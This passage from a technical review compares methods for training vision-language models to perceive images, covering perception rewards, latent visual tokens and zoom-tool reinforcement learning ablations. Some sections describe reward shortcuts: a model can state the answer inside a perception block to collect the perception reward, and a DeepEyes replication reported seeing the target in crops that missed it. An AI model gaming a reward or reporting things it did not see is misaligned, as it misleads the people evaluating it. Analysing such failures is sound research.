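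The same 14-billion-parameter model also marks the final answer, which gives the outcome reward $R_O$. It follows a written procedure in which it identifies the type of answer, extracts the answer, then compares it with the correct one by the rules for that type. On 273 deliberately difficult pairs of answers, this procedure matched human labels 91.9% of the time, compared with 79.1% for asking the model directly whether the two answers were equivalent.

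### Directing the penalty

The return of a rollout $\tau$ combines the two rewards:

$$R(\tau) = R_O(\tau) + \lambda R_P(\tau)$$

Its advantage $A$ is the return minus the group's average, as in GRPO but without dividing by the standard deviation. So far every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the final answer is wrong, MoCA changes the advantage of the perception tokens only:

$$A_{\text{perception}} = \begin{cases} A + \alpha_{\text{protect}}\,|A| & \text{if } R_P = 1 \text{ (bad thinking)} \\ A - \alpha_{\text{punish}}\,|A| & \text{if } R_P = 0 \text{ (bad seeing)} \end{cases}$$

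Take a group of four rollouts. Two are right in both respects, one has good perception but a wrong answer, and one fails on both. The table first uses illustrative settings, with $\lambda$ and both adjustment factors at 0.5, which make the effect easy to see. Its last column applies the settings Wang and colleagues trained with, $\lambda = 0.3$ and both factors at 0.2, to the same four rollouts. (Their actual groups had eight.)

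| Answer | Perception | Return | Advantage | Advantage on perception tokens | The same with the training settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sufficient | 1.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Right | Sufficient | 1.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Wrong | Sufficient | 0.5 | −0.375 | −0.19 | −0.34 |
| Wrong | Insufficient | 0 | −0.875 | −1.31 | −0.87 |

The perception tokens get half as large a penalty as the reasoning tokens in the third rollout, and one and a half times as large a penalty in the fourth. The actual training settings adjust the penalty by only a fifth in either direction, so the method shifts the blame only slightly towards one kind of block.

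Under these formulas, if every rollout in a group gets the answer wrong, ordinary GRPO learns nothing, but MoCA can still learn from the rollouts that described the image well. For example, with the training settings, if one of four wrong rollouts has sufficient perception, it gets an advantage of +0.225. This also makes its reasoning tokens more likely, even though the reasoning led to a wrong answer.

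The other consequence is that training can slightly encourage perception blocks that failed the test, because the rule doesn't change the reward when the answer is right but the perception is insufficient. For example, if the returns are 1.3, 1.3, 1.0 and 0, the third rollout has an advantage of +0.1.

### What each part contributes

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. The scores below are percentages. The first three columns show tests that depend mainly on perception (InfoVQA asks about infographics), while MMMU and MathVista depend more on reasoning.

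| Version | V* | HR-Bench 4K | InfoVQA | MMMU | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71.4 | 69.2 | 80.7 | 54.3 | 68.2 |
| Block format by prompting only | 68.3 | 66.5 | 78.1 | 49.9 | 65.7 |
| Trained on outcome reward only | 79.7 | 70.1 | 82.3 | 55.3 | 74.4 |
| Both rewards, no adjustment by block | 83.1 | 72.5 | 84.3 | 54.6 | 74.1 |
| Full MoCA | 86.6 | 74.2 | 87.0 | 54.8 | 73.8 |

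Asking an untrained model to write perception blocks makes it worse on all five tests, so any benefit from the format has to come from training.

On V*, the full method gains 15.2 points over the base model, and ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers accounts for 8.3 of them. The perception reward and the adjustment by block add the other 6.9, in two steps of about equal size. Each step is only six or seven questions out of 191, which would be weak evidence by itself, but scores on HR-Bench and InfoVQA also rise at both steps. The perception reward doesn't help on the two reasoning tests, where the model trained only on final answers scores slightly higher. This pattern is what one would expect if the reward improves perception specifically.

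The reward may not account for all of the 6.9 points, however. Wang and colleagues describe the outcome-only version as standard GRPO, and the one GRPO answer they print has no perception blocks. If that version never used perception blocks, the two versions differ in format as well as reward.

MoCA was trained on 44,851 questions, including 8,905 about high-resolution scenes that were taken from the Pixel Reasoner data and are much like the questions in V*. The ablations hold the data constant, but the gain over the base model includes the effect of this training data. Training data also affects the comparisons with other trained models, where MoCA beats Pixel Reasoner on V* and trails DeepEyes.

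### How reliable the reader is

The blindfolded reader also makes mistakes. To estimate how many, Wang and colleagues sampled 979 sets of perception blocks and asked three crowdworkers whether each set contained enough information to deduce the correct answer. The reader's judgment matched the majority's in 86.3% of cases. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.707, where 1 is perfect agreement.

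The reader showed little tendency toward either kind of error. The workers judged 640 sets of descriptions sufficient and 339 insufficient, and the reader wrongly failed 14% of the sufficient sets and wrongly passed 13% of the insufficient ones. Wang and colleagues call its errors mainly conservative because it wrongly failed 90 sets and wrongly passed 44, but there were almost twice as many sufficient sets as insufficient ones.

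They also argue that the protection rule makes training robust to wrongful failures. This doesn't follow from the formula. Protection applies only when $R_P = 1$, and a wrongful failure sets $R_P$ to 0. If the answer is also wrong, the rule increases the penalty on a good description. Small adjustment factors and the group average limit the damage.

### A perception block can state the answer

The easiest way to pass the blindfolded test is to put the answer in the perception block. The human check wouldn't expose this, because the workers saw the correct answer and judged whether the text supported it, and a block that states the answer would count as support. The instruction reserves perception blocks for evidence, but the reward doesn't enforce this. The length penalty doesn't discourage it either, since an answer is usually short.

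In a sample output from MoCA, a perception block gives the answer as well as describing the image. The task is to identify which of four company logos is missing from a set of slides. The block lists Facebook, Cargo and Manta as present and AWS as missing, then adds that AWS is the correct answer, so a reader of the block could copy the answer from it.

The extra sentence is fairly harmless here, because the report of which logos are present already answers the question. Many perception questions are like this. If the question is what a sign says, an honest description of the sign is also the answer, so no test could tell the two apart.

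The problem is more serious when the model has to reason from the evidence to the answer. It could work out the area of a triangle in a reasoning block, repeat the result in a perception block and earn the perception reward. $R_P$ would then mostly duplicate $R_O$. The ablations suggest that this didn't happen on a large scale. A duplicate reward should have added little, and it's hard to see why its effect would be concentrated on the perception tests. But Wang and colleagues don't measure how often perception blocks leak answers.

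Miao and colleagues treat this kind of shortcut as a key failure and try to block it. In PRCO, the same model alternates between two roles, one that writes a description suited to the question and one that answers from it. A separate language model checks each description for leaked answers. The reward for description $c$ of question $q$ is

$$r(c) = \big(1 - \text{leak}(q, c)\big) \times (\text{share of correct answers based on } c)$$

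where $\text{leak}$ is 1 if the checker finds the answer in the description, so a leaking description earns nothing. This suits the maths and diagram questions that PRCO trains on. On a question about a sign, a strict checker could penalise exactly the right description.

Conversely, a model can answer correctly even though its description doesn't support the answer. *Vision-SR1* reports how often this happens, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the reader. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained with the blindfolded reward, the rate ranged from 4.2% to 13.4% across seven benchmarks. The simple average over the seven is 8.7% both with and without the reward. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the average is 8.4% with the reward and 9.1% without it. Li, Yu and colleagues call these cases language shortcuts, meaning that the model guessed from prior knowledge. But the image stays in the context, so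 in some cases the model may instead have used a detail that it never wrote down.

### What words leave out

A perception block adds text about an image but no pixels, so it can't restore lettering that was lost when the image was shrunk. Wang and colleagues don't address this limitation, but they didn't need to for their results, since typical V* and HR-Bench 4K images fit within Qwen2.5-VL's default limit. They don't report results on HR-Bench 8K, which would have been a harder test.

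They do address images that are hard to describe in words, and concede that a maze can't "be trivially converted to text". They answer that step-by-step reasoning needs only certain discrete facts from an image, such as "the slope is positive", and that a perception block only has to supply those. This is a good answer for graphs, tables and documents. But in a maze, which walls matter depends on the route, and finding the route is most of the visual work, so the answer doesn't cover such tasks.

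If training did include mazes, every description might fail the blindfolded test. $R_P$ would then be zero for every rollout in the group and would not change how any of them compares with the average. But the rule for bad seeing would still increase the penalty on perception tokens in any wrong rollout with a below-average return. A model could avoid this penalty by writing the solved route into the perception block, which is the answer leak again.

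Descriptions of less exotic images lose information too. Miao and colleagues say that short descriptions may drop layout, texture, fine spatial relations and geometric detail, among other things. This loss limits the training signal more than the final answer, because both MoCA and PRCO let the model use the image when it answers.

When the answering role in PRCO had both the image and the description from the start of training, it tended to ignore the description. Miao and colleagues therefore withheld the image from that role for the first 40 of 200 training steps. Without this warm-up, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.2% over eight benchmarks, down from 49.6%.

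### Generating visual tokens in place of words

A model can also get around the limits of language by generating tokens that are closer to an image. These differ from the encoder's visual tokens because the model produces them itself, partway through its answer, before continuing in text.

In *Perception Tokens Enhance Visual Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Bigverdi, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write its own depth maps. They first trained a small network to compress a 320 by 320 depth map into a 10 by 10 grid, with each cell holding one of 128 codes. They then added these codes to the vocabulary of LLaVA 1.5, an open model with 13 billion parameters. To say which marked point in a photo is closest to the camera, the model writes the coordinates of the points, then 100 depth codes, then its answer. A specialist depth estimator supplied the training maps, but it doesn't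 run when the model answers. For counting, the model similarly writes bounding boxes before its answer.

The researchers tested depth perception on 124 photos, in four versions with two to five marked points. Their model averaged 61.6% accuracy, compared with 55.2% for the same model trained to answer directly. They describe this as a gain on BLINK, but on the original two-point BLINK task their model did worse, at 64.5% against 68.5%. The gain comes from the versions with more marked points, and reaches 13.7 percentage points with five. The comparison also isn't entirely fair, because the direct-answer model trained on 500 labelled images, while the other model also trained on 20,000 depth maps. That extra training might have helped even if the model never wrote a depth code in its answers.

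When a program decoded the depth maps the model had generated and compared the values at the marked points, it found the right answer 91.9% of the time on the two-point task. The model itself was right 64.5% of the time. GPT-5 Mini had much the same trouble with depth maps from an outside tool, so producing the map internally doesn't remove the problem of reading it.

*ViThinker* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the generated tokens optional. It gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B four query tokens, one each for object outlines, depth, edges and general patch features. When the model writes a query token, the next four positions hold continuous internal states instead of words. In training, a loss pulls these states towards the output of a specialist vision model for that kind of feature. When answering, the model produces the states itself, without running the specialists. A small penalty on query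 tokens discourages unnecessary ones.

ViThinker averaged 70.9% over seven vision benchmark scores, against 65.1% for its base model. On CV-Bench, a test of 2D and 3D perception, it scored 81.4% with an average of 8.6 generated visual tokens, almost the same as the 81.6% it reached with all 16. Randomly removing queries to get a similar number of tokens lowered the score to 74.9%, which suggests that the model chooses useful queries. These figures need some caution because an ablation in the same paper gives 78.2% on CV-Bench for what appears to be the same full training.

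In *Interleaved Latent Visual Reasoning with Selective Perceptual Modeling*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) dropped the fixed feature types. Their model, ILVR, switches between text and blocks of eight latent tokens. Normally a model turns its internal state into a word and feeds that word back in as the next input. In a latent block, ILVR feeds the state itself back in. Between reasoning steps, the training examples contain helper images, such as a crop or the scene after a move. A slowly updated copy of the model selects the eight features of each helper image that best fit the reasoning so far, and ILVR learns to generate states that resemble them. A second training stage drops this target and trains only on the text.

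COMT questions involve creating, deleting, selecting or updating parts of an image. ILVR built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 60.8% on COMT, compared with 56.0% for Mirage, which generates a single latent block before reasoning in text, and 55.8% for the same base model trained on text-only reasoning. Unlike a perception block, a latent block isn't readable, so a user can't check what the model recorded in it.

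### Whether the answer depends on the generated tokens

A higher score doesn't prove that the latent tokens carry visual evidence, because training on the examples might improve the model in other ways. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested whether the tokens matter in ILVR and three similar models, LVR, Monet and LanteRn. When each model reached its latent block, they replaced the contents with zeros, random noise or features from an unrelated image, or skipped the block. For every model on both BLINK and V*, at least one of these replacements left accuracy within two points of normal.

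Giving the models better latents barely helped either. On VisCoT, a dataset that marks the region relevant to each question, ILVR scored 62% with its own latent tokens, 61% with noise and 63% with tokens computed from the correct region. These tests didn't include COMT, so ILVR's gain there might still depend on its latents, but these results make that less likely.

*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* traces the problem largely to the training data. The helper images are mostly crops or lightly marked copies of the original, which the model already has in its context. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) likewise notes that even informative latent tokens can be unnecessary when the model can get the answer straight from the image.

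To check this explanation, Viveiros and colleagues trained LanteRn on images with the relevant region masked, so that only the latent tokens contained it. The model now relied on them, scoring 75% with the correct tokens and 61% or less with uninformative ones. The researchers then tried a puzzle about rotating Tetris-like shapes, where the helper image shows the rotation. The model scored 86% with correct latent tokens but 33% with tokens it generated itself. Guessing gives 25%, and a model trained with dummy tokens scored 34%. So the model can use latent tokens that add information, but it couldn't generate them for this puzzle.

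*UniVLR* (2026) reports a partial exception, a model that reasons in latent tokens without writing out any steps. Setting those tokens to zero lowered its accuracy on the multi-object half of HR-Bench 8K from 58.8% to 53.2%. This drop is ambiguous because the model was not trained on zeroed tokens, which may simply disrupt it. A milder change, replacing the later latent tokens with copies of the first, lowered accuracy on the single-object half from 78.8% to 73.0%. The latent tokens probably do carry some evidence, although the model keeps most of its accuracy without it.

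Reasoning in words may work better than reasoning in latent space. In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced the helper images in Monet's training data with written descriptions of what they show, and filtered out bad examples. The resulting model, CapImagine, scored 85.9% on V*, compared with 83.3% for Monet and 76.4% for the Qwen2.5-VL-7B base model in their setup. Monet scored only 79.6% when retrained on the same filtered examples, so the filtering doesn't explain CapImagine's lead.

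Li, Chen and colleagues also set all of Monet's latent tokens to the same value, which raised its V* score by half a point. When they rewrote CapImagine's descriptions, its score fell sharply to 22.5%. This contrast exaggerates the difference between the models, because Monet received tokens with no information, whereas CapImagine received text that another model had written to lead it to a wrong answer. The drop shows that CapImagine's answers follow its descriptions, but not that it needed them to answer correctly.

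A better test of whether the descriptions are needed is a version of CapImagine trained with a single placeholder token in place of each description. It scored 82.7% on V*, 3.2 points below CapImagine, and 74.1% on HR-Bench 4K, the same as CapImagine. About two-thirds of CapImagine's gain over the base model on V*, and all of its gain on HR-Bench 4K, therefore came from the rest of the training and not from putting the visual evidence into words.

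## The same model tested with and without the zoom tool

Much of CapImagine's improvement came from training in general, not from the descriptions it learned to write. A model trained to zoom could improve for the same reason, with the tool adding little. The most direct check is to test the same model with and without the tool. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this throughout training, using a method they call MED (Measure, Explain, Diagnose).

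### Two models, 21 checkpoints

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no earlier training with a crop tool, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which its developers had already trained to use one. They ran GRPO on about 15,000 questions, roughly 80% of them from the training data of Thyme and Mini-o3. Each rollout received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no bonus for cropping.

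Every 80 updates they saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that stage. Counting the untrained model, this gave 21 checkpoints per model. Each one answered V*, both versions of HR-Bench and the three sets of VisualProbe under two conditions. Tool-free accuracy is the score when the prompt doesn't mention a tool. Tool-available accuracy is the score when the prompt describes the crop tool and the model may call it or not. These are the averages over the six benchmarks, with differences taken from unrounded scores:

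| Model | Condition | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Tool-free | 48.4 | 63.4 | +15.0 |
| | Tool-available | 41.9 | 65.4 | +23.4 |
| | Gap | −6.4 | +2.0 | +8.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Tool-free | 53.0 | 69.3 | +16.3 |
| | Tool-available | 61.2 | 74.2 | +13.0 |
| | Gap | +8.2 | +4.9 | −3.3 |

The zoom tool lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy at the start of training but raised it slightly by the end. It helped Qwen3-VL throughout, though by less at the end. Accuracy without the tool rose by at least 15 points in both models, even though the vision encoder was frozen. Some of that rise may be better guessing or better-formatted answers. The rest must come from the language model making better use of what the encoder already supplied, so a good share of the original failures were computation-bound.

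### Splitting the gap into four parts

A gap of two points could mean that the tool fixed two questions in a hundred and broke none, or that it fixed 20 and broke 18. To tell these cases apart, Ma and colleagues sort the questions by their tool-free result. Let $F$ be the questions that a checkpoint gets wrong tool-free and $S$ the questions it gets right, so that tool-free accuracy is $P(S)$. With ✓ for a right answer and ✗ for a wrong one when the tool is available, tool-available accuracy is

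$$P(F)\,P(✓ \mid F) + P(S)\,P(✓ \mid S)$$

Subtracting $P(S)$ gives the gap $G$. Since $P(✓ \mid S) - 1 = -P(✗ \mid S)$,

$$G = P(F)\,P(✓ \mid F) - P(S)\,P(✗ \mid S)$$

In other words, the gap equals the failures fixed minus the successes broken. On each question the model either calls the tool ($c$) or doesn't ($\neg c$), so both terms split again:

$$\begin{aligned} G = \;& P(F)\,P(c \mid F)\,P(✓ \mid c, F) && \text{failures fixed after a call} \\ +\;& P(F)\,P(\neg c \mid F)\,P(✓ \mid \neg c, F) && \text{failures fixed without a call} \\ -\;& P(S)\,P(c \mid S)\,P(✗ \mid c, S) && \text{successes broken after a call} \\ -\;& P(S)\,P(\neg c \mid S)\,P(✗ \mid \neg c, S) && \text{successes broken without a call} \end{aligned}$$

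Take 100 questions, of which the model gets 60 right tool-free (the numbers are illustrative):

| | After a call | Without a call |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool-free, right with the tool available | 8 | 2 |
| Right tool-free, wrong with the tool available | 3 | 1 |

The gap is 8 + 2 − 3 − 1 = 6 points, and tool-available accuracy is 66%. The right-hand column shows answers that changed even though the model never called the tool. This can happen because adding the tool's description to the prompt can by itself change an answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

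Each part is a product of three factors: the share of such questions, how often the model calls the tool on them, and how often those calls lead to the outcome. If the model calls the tool on 20 of its 40 failures and gets 8 of those right, the first part is 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.08. Now suppose training lifts tool-free accuracy to 70%. Only 30 failures are left, so at the same calling and success rates the tool fixes 6 questions. The tool's contribution shrinks even though the model uses it as well as before.

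Something like this happened to Qwen3-VL, whose tool-free failures fell from 47% of the questions to 31%. The outcomes of its calls changed too:

| Outcome of a call | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before → after (%) | Qwen3-VL-8B, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed a question the model gets wrong tool-free | 9.7 → 13.2 | 41.1 → 36.6 |
| Broke a question the model gets right tool-free | 39.8 → 4.4 | 15.7 → 6.8 |

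Breakage drops sharply, but fixing changes so little that the 95% intervals before and after training overlap for both models. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models learned to "safely coexist" with the tool more than to master it. Qwen3-VL largely had the skill before training. Its tool calls were already useful, fixing more than a third of the questions it would otherwise have failed, and training didn't improve on that.

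A flat success rate could hide progress, because the questions left in $F$ get harder as training goes on. The team therefore tracked a fixed set of questions that the untrained model had failed. Tool calls corrected more of these failures as training went on, but there was little improvement on questions that the model still failed without the tool. The fixed set includes questions that the trained model can now answer without the tool, so part of the rise probably reflects better perception.

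### What "over 70%" refers to

Ma and colleagues summarise the tool's part in the improvement with a single number. Let $f(t)$ be the change in tool-free accuracy since the start of training, and $\Delta(t)$ the change in the gap. The tool's share is

$$S_{\text{tool}} = \frac{\int |\Delta(t)|\,dt}{\int |f(t)|\,dt + \int |\Delta(t)|\,dt}$$

The share is 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL, so they conclude that tool-free improvement accounts for over 70% of the learning progress. Others have repeated the figure more loosely. For example, *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes over 70% of the gains after reinforcement learning to intrinsic capability.

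The formula adds up the size of each change over the whole of training, so the share it gives the tool can differ from the tool's share of the final gain. Suppose tool-free accuracy is up by 5, 10 and 15 points at three checkpoints, while the gap is up by 8 at all three. The sums are 30 and 24, which gives the tool a share of 0.44, although at the last checkpoint it accounts for 8 of 23 points, or 0.35. Ma and colleagues also rescale each benchmark by its own largest change before averaging, so a benchmark where scores barely changed counts as much as one where they changed a lot.

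The final scores for Qwen2.5-VL lead to a similar estimate, with 15.0 of the 23.4 points gained, or 64%, also appearing without the tool. For Qwen3-VL, the figure is misleading as a share of gains. The tool's advantage shrank, but the absolute value signs remove the direction of change, so the 0.22 measures the size of that decline. Tool-free accuracy rose by more than the total gain, of which it supposedly explains 78%. The intervals are also wide, at 0.20 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.10 to 0.31 for Qwen3-VL.

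Even with these qualifications, most of what these two models gained from training with a zoom tool remained when they were tested without it.

### Training without any tool

That could be because practice with crops improved the models' perception, or because the questions and rewards did so on their own. Ma and colleagues repeated the training without the tool and compared tool-free accuracy at the end.

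| Model | Trained without the tool | Trained with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.644 | 0.636 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.678 | 0.681 |

The scores are nearly equal, and across the checkpoints the two versions differed by less than two points on average. The improvement without the tool therefore seems to come from ordinary reinforcement learning on suitable questions. (Qwen3-VL has 68.1% here and 69.3% above because the team's figures for the same quantity vary slightly between tables.)

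Qwen2.5-VL scored 65.4% when trained with the tool and then using it, about one point above the 64.4% of the version that never had a tool. For Qwen3-VL, the difference was about six points, 74.2% against 67.8%. But Qwen3-VL's tool calls followed much the same course whether or not this round of training included the tool, so most of those six points probably come from its earlier training.

The team also tried a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool. Qwen2.5-VL then called the tool more often. It got more questions right that it had missed without the tool, but also missed more that it had previously got right. Qwen3-VL hardly changed.

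### Removing the tool and forbidding it

There is more than one way to switch a tool off. An experimenter can leave it out of the prompt, or describe it and forbid the model to call it. The second option looks fairer, since the prompt stays closer to the one used in training. Ma and colleagues tried both on the untrained models (all figures are percentages):

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL: no tool | Forbidden | Available | Qwen3-VL: no tool | Forbidden | Available |
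|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 78.0 | 74.3 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 57.1 | 90.1 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 69.2 | 66.9 | 70.6 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 79.5 |
| HR-Bench 8K | 64.9 | 61.6 | 62.5 | 71.0 | 56.8 | 72.4 |
| VisualProbe easy | 39.0 | 24.8 | 21.3 | 41.8 | 27.0 | 56.7 |
| VisualProbe medium | 16.4 | 14.6 | 12.7 | 23.5 | 16.8 | 37.7 |
| VisualProbe hard | 22.6 | 13.2 | 11.3 | 24.5 | 17.9 | 31.1 |
| Average | 48.4 | 42.6 | 42.2 | 53.0 | 40.0 | 61.2 |

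Describing a tool and forbidding its use lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score by 5.8 points and Qwen3-VL's by 13.0. On V*, Qwen3-VL lost more than 25 points. If the forbidden condition were the baseline, the tool would appear to give Qwen3-VL 21.2 points instead of 8.2, but most of that apparent gain would be recovery from a handicap the experiment created. A comparison with and without a tool is therefore hard to interpret unless it includes the exact wording of the prompt used in the no-tool condition.

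Pixel counts also don't explain why the tool helped more on some benchmarks than others. Qwen3-VL gained only 1.4 points from it on HR-Bench 8K, whose images lose the most detail when shrunk, but around 14 on the easy and medium sets of VisualProbe. Perhaps a target in an 8K image is too faint in the first view for the model to crop the right area.

### The failures that remained

Ma and colleagues examined why the trained Qwen2.5-VL still failed. They took questions from V*, HR-Bench 4K and VisualProbe hard that the model got wrong without the tool both before and after training. With the tool available, it still got 370 of these wrong. It had called the tool on 99 of them and not on the other 271. Two of the researchers labelled all 99 failures where the model called the tool and a random 100 of those where it didn't.

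Of the 100 failures without a zoom call, 82 were judged to be cases where the model should have made one. Of the 99 failures with a call, 52 had the wrong crop. In another 37, the crop contained enough evidence but the model still answered wrongly, and in the remaining 10 the target was still too small or ambiguous after zooming.

If the sample is representative, missed zoom calls account for about 220 of the 370 failures and misplaced crops for only 52. *Learning Where to Look* found that Qwen3-VL-8B instead failed mostly by cropping the wrong place. The two findings are compatible because Qwen2.5-VL had to learn zooming from scratch under a reward that never encouraged it, so not zooming was its main problem. But more calls alone would probably not have helped it much, because its calls corrected only about one in eight of the failures it made without the tool.

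### The same split in two agents that write code

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, ran a similar test on Thyme and on DeepEyesV2, a successor to DeepEyes that also writes code. The tests covered high-resolution photos, text recognition, charts and mathematics. In the "off" condition, the prompt forbade code and asked for reasoning in text. For questions on which the agent did use its tool, the outcomes were as follows (in percent):

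| Agent | Right both ways | Wrong both ways | Fixed by having the tool | Broken by having the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyesV2 | 52.3 | 29.0 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Thyme | 71.3 | 20.3 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

The tool fixed about as many answers as it broke, so a comparison of average scores would have hidden its effect on individual questions. It changed the result on nearly one in five of the questions where DeepEyesV2 called it. Thyme seldom used its tool, so its numbers are based on only about 800 calls.

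Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the agents weren't trained to work with code forbidden. But if the prompt had harmed them as it harmed the untrained Qwen models, the tool would have looked better than it is. This flaw therefore can't explain why the tool looks so weak.

They also report that 93.2% of the questions DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those Thyme solved with tools, were solvable without them. They counted a question as solvable if either the agent with its tool off or a separately trained text-only model got it right. This allows two attempts without tools, so the percentages somewhat overstate how dispensable the tools are.

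### Why the gap can't be credited to the crop

Making the zoom tool available changes several things at once. The prompt gets longer, the model takes extra turns, and it has to write down what it is looking for and where before it receives new pixels. Any of these could improve an answer. Writing "handbag, lower left" might help a model extract the handbag from tokens it already had. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports effects between −3.7 and +21.3 points for six models tested with and without the tool, and points out that this comparison can't separate the effect of the returned image from the effect of calling the tool.

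To narrow this down, Ma and colleagues inspected every question that the final models fixed after a call. They counted a crop as helpful only if both the human raters and Gemini 3 Pro thought so. By that standard, 63% of Qwen2.5-VL's 82 fixes and 93% of Qwen3-VL's 187 involved a helpful crop. The crop therefore probably contributed in most cases, but a crop that looks helpful can still be redundant. Guo and colleagues had a model pick out the calls that seemed to supply new and correct information. Even with its tool off, DeepEyesV2 solved 59.7% of the questions with such calls, and Thyme solved 79.4%.

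A gap near zero is just as ambiguous. It reflects how a particular model uses its tool, so a model that misses most of its opportunities to zoom will show a small gap even on images where zooming would help. The gap also doesn't show whether the model reads its crops correctly. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, repeated the DeepEyes training and found that tool-free accuracy rose by 11.4 points on V*, to 83.3%, and by 4.2 points on HR-Bench 4K, to 73.5%. The model kept calling its tool, and by the end of training it reported seeing the target in every first crop, including crops that missed the target completely. Accuracy rose both with and without the tool, so neither score revealed these false reports.

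### Models that stop calling the tool

A bonus kept DeepEyes zooming. Without one, a model may stop using the tool altogether if its tool-free answers keep improving. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 65,000 examples of tool use and then applied reinforcement learning. The model had stopped calling tools by step 300 and still made no calls at step 800.

The learning trap that Su and colleagues described affects models that are still bad at zooming. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, saw the same decline in zooming in a model that could already zoom. They trained the finished Mini-o3 further on 1,200 questions about 3D spatial relations, such as which of two objects is higher up or which way a person is facing. The share of rollouts with a crop fell from about 20% to 2% within 80 steps. Meanwhile, accuracy on 3DSRBench, a test of 5,250 such questions, rose from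 54.5% to 59.2%.

They suspect tool use loses out because a rollout with a crop is longer and has more steps that can go wrong. But they had already removed two known penalties on long rollouts, and the decline happened anyway, so the cause remains uncertain.

Rewarding the model for zooming did not help much. With the DeepEyes bonus, every rollout contained a crop by the end of training, and accuracy was 59.9%. The extra crops mostly covered the same parts of the image. Kim and colleagues sampled 50 rollouts per question and measured how much the crop boxes overlapped, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical boxes). The average was 0.554 without the bonus and 0.557 with it. Asked whether a man faced the dressing room or the baby, the model without the bonus kept cropping the man's upper body and neglected the pushchair.

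Their remedy rewards variety instead of tool use. It adds the model's average entropy $H_t$, its uncertainty about each next token, to the training objective with the weight

$$\lambda_t = 0.03 \times \max(0.9 - H_t,\; 0)$$

The weight is 0.012 at an entropy of 0.5 and zero above 0.9, so the term acts only when the model's outputs become too uniform. A fixed weight had either done nothing or made the model repeat itself in loops and mix languages. With the adaptive weight, the overlap between crops fell to 0.494 and accuracy reached 62.9%, although tool use still dropped to about 3%. Applying the term for only the first 60 of 100 steps gave 62.5% accuracy.

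The crucial comparison is with models that could not crop at all, in training or in testing:

| Accuracy on 3DSRBench (%) | Tool allowed | Tool banned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.2 | 58.1 |
| With the entropy term | 62.9 | 57.8 |

The entropy term adds 3.7 points when the model can crop and nothing when it can't. Kim and colleagues interpret this as scaffolding, meaning that varied crops early in training teach the model something that it keeps after it stops cropping. The result fits better with the MED control than it first appears to, because both experiments found that access to a tool left little lasting benefit under ordinary training (1.1 points in Kim and colleagues' experiment and about zero in the MED control). Only the added exploration made a clear difference, and Ma and colleagues didn't test that.

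The scaffolding account needs more support, however. The 62.9% is the best score during training, but the 3% tool use was measured at the end, so the best checkpoint may still have been cropping more. On CV-Bench-3D, a simpler test of depth and distance, the entropy version scored 78.8% and Mini-o3 scored 77.6%, both below the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 82.9%. When the experiment was repeated on radiology images, with tools that included text recognition, detection and segmentation, the methods ranked in the same order but scored closer together, at 46.3% for ordinary training, 47.2% with a tool bonus and 48.8% with the entropy term.

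A bonus for tool use seems to prevent the decline only in some set-ups. In *FaithEyes* (2026), the average number of calls still dropped towards zero when the model received a bonus for using tools in correct answers. A separate reward for each helpful call, whether or not the final answer was correct, kept the model using its tools. The system also penalised failed calls, which discouraged the model from writing broken code.

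The decline in tool calls is not always harmless. In *PyVision-RL*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that writes Python, and added a bonus of 0.1 to the reward for a correct answer for every tool call. Without the bonus, calls quickly became rare. Averaged over seven benchmarks of visual search and mathematics, the model trained without the bonus was slightly ahead early on but fell behind after about 500 steps. Steps in different set-ups aren't equivalent, but the 3DSRBench runs ended at 100 steps and could have missed a disadvantage that appears so late.

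## Experiments that change the image the tool returns

An experimenter can isolate the effect of the crop by letting the model call its tool as usual and then returning a different image. Switching the tool off can't isolate that effect. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang and colleagues (a different team from MoCA's) audited six models on five benchmarks. They first turned the tool on and off, then replaced every crop in a rollout, and finally replaced one crop at a time.

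### Six models with the tool on and off

In the first comparison, each model received either its official tool prompt or a short prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and mentioned no tool. Each cell below gives the accuracy without the tool in percent, followed in brackets by the change in percentage points with the tool.

| Model | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | VisualProbe | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
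|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 (0.0) | 76.4 (−1.4) | 72.6 (−0.6) | 42.9 (0.0) | 54.9 (−0.2) |
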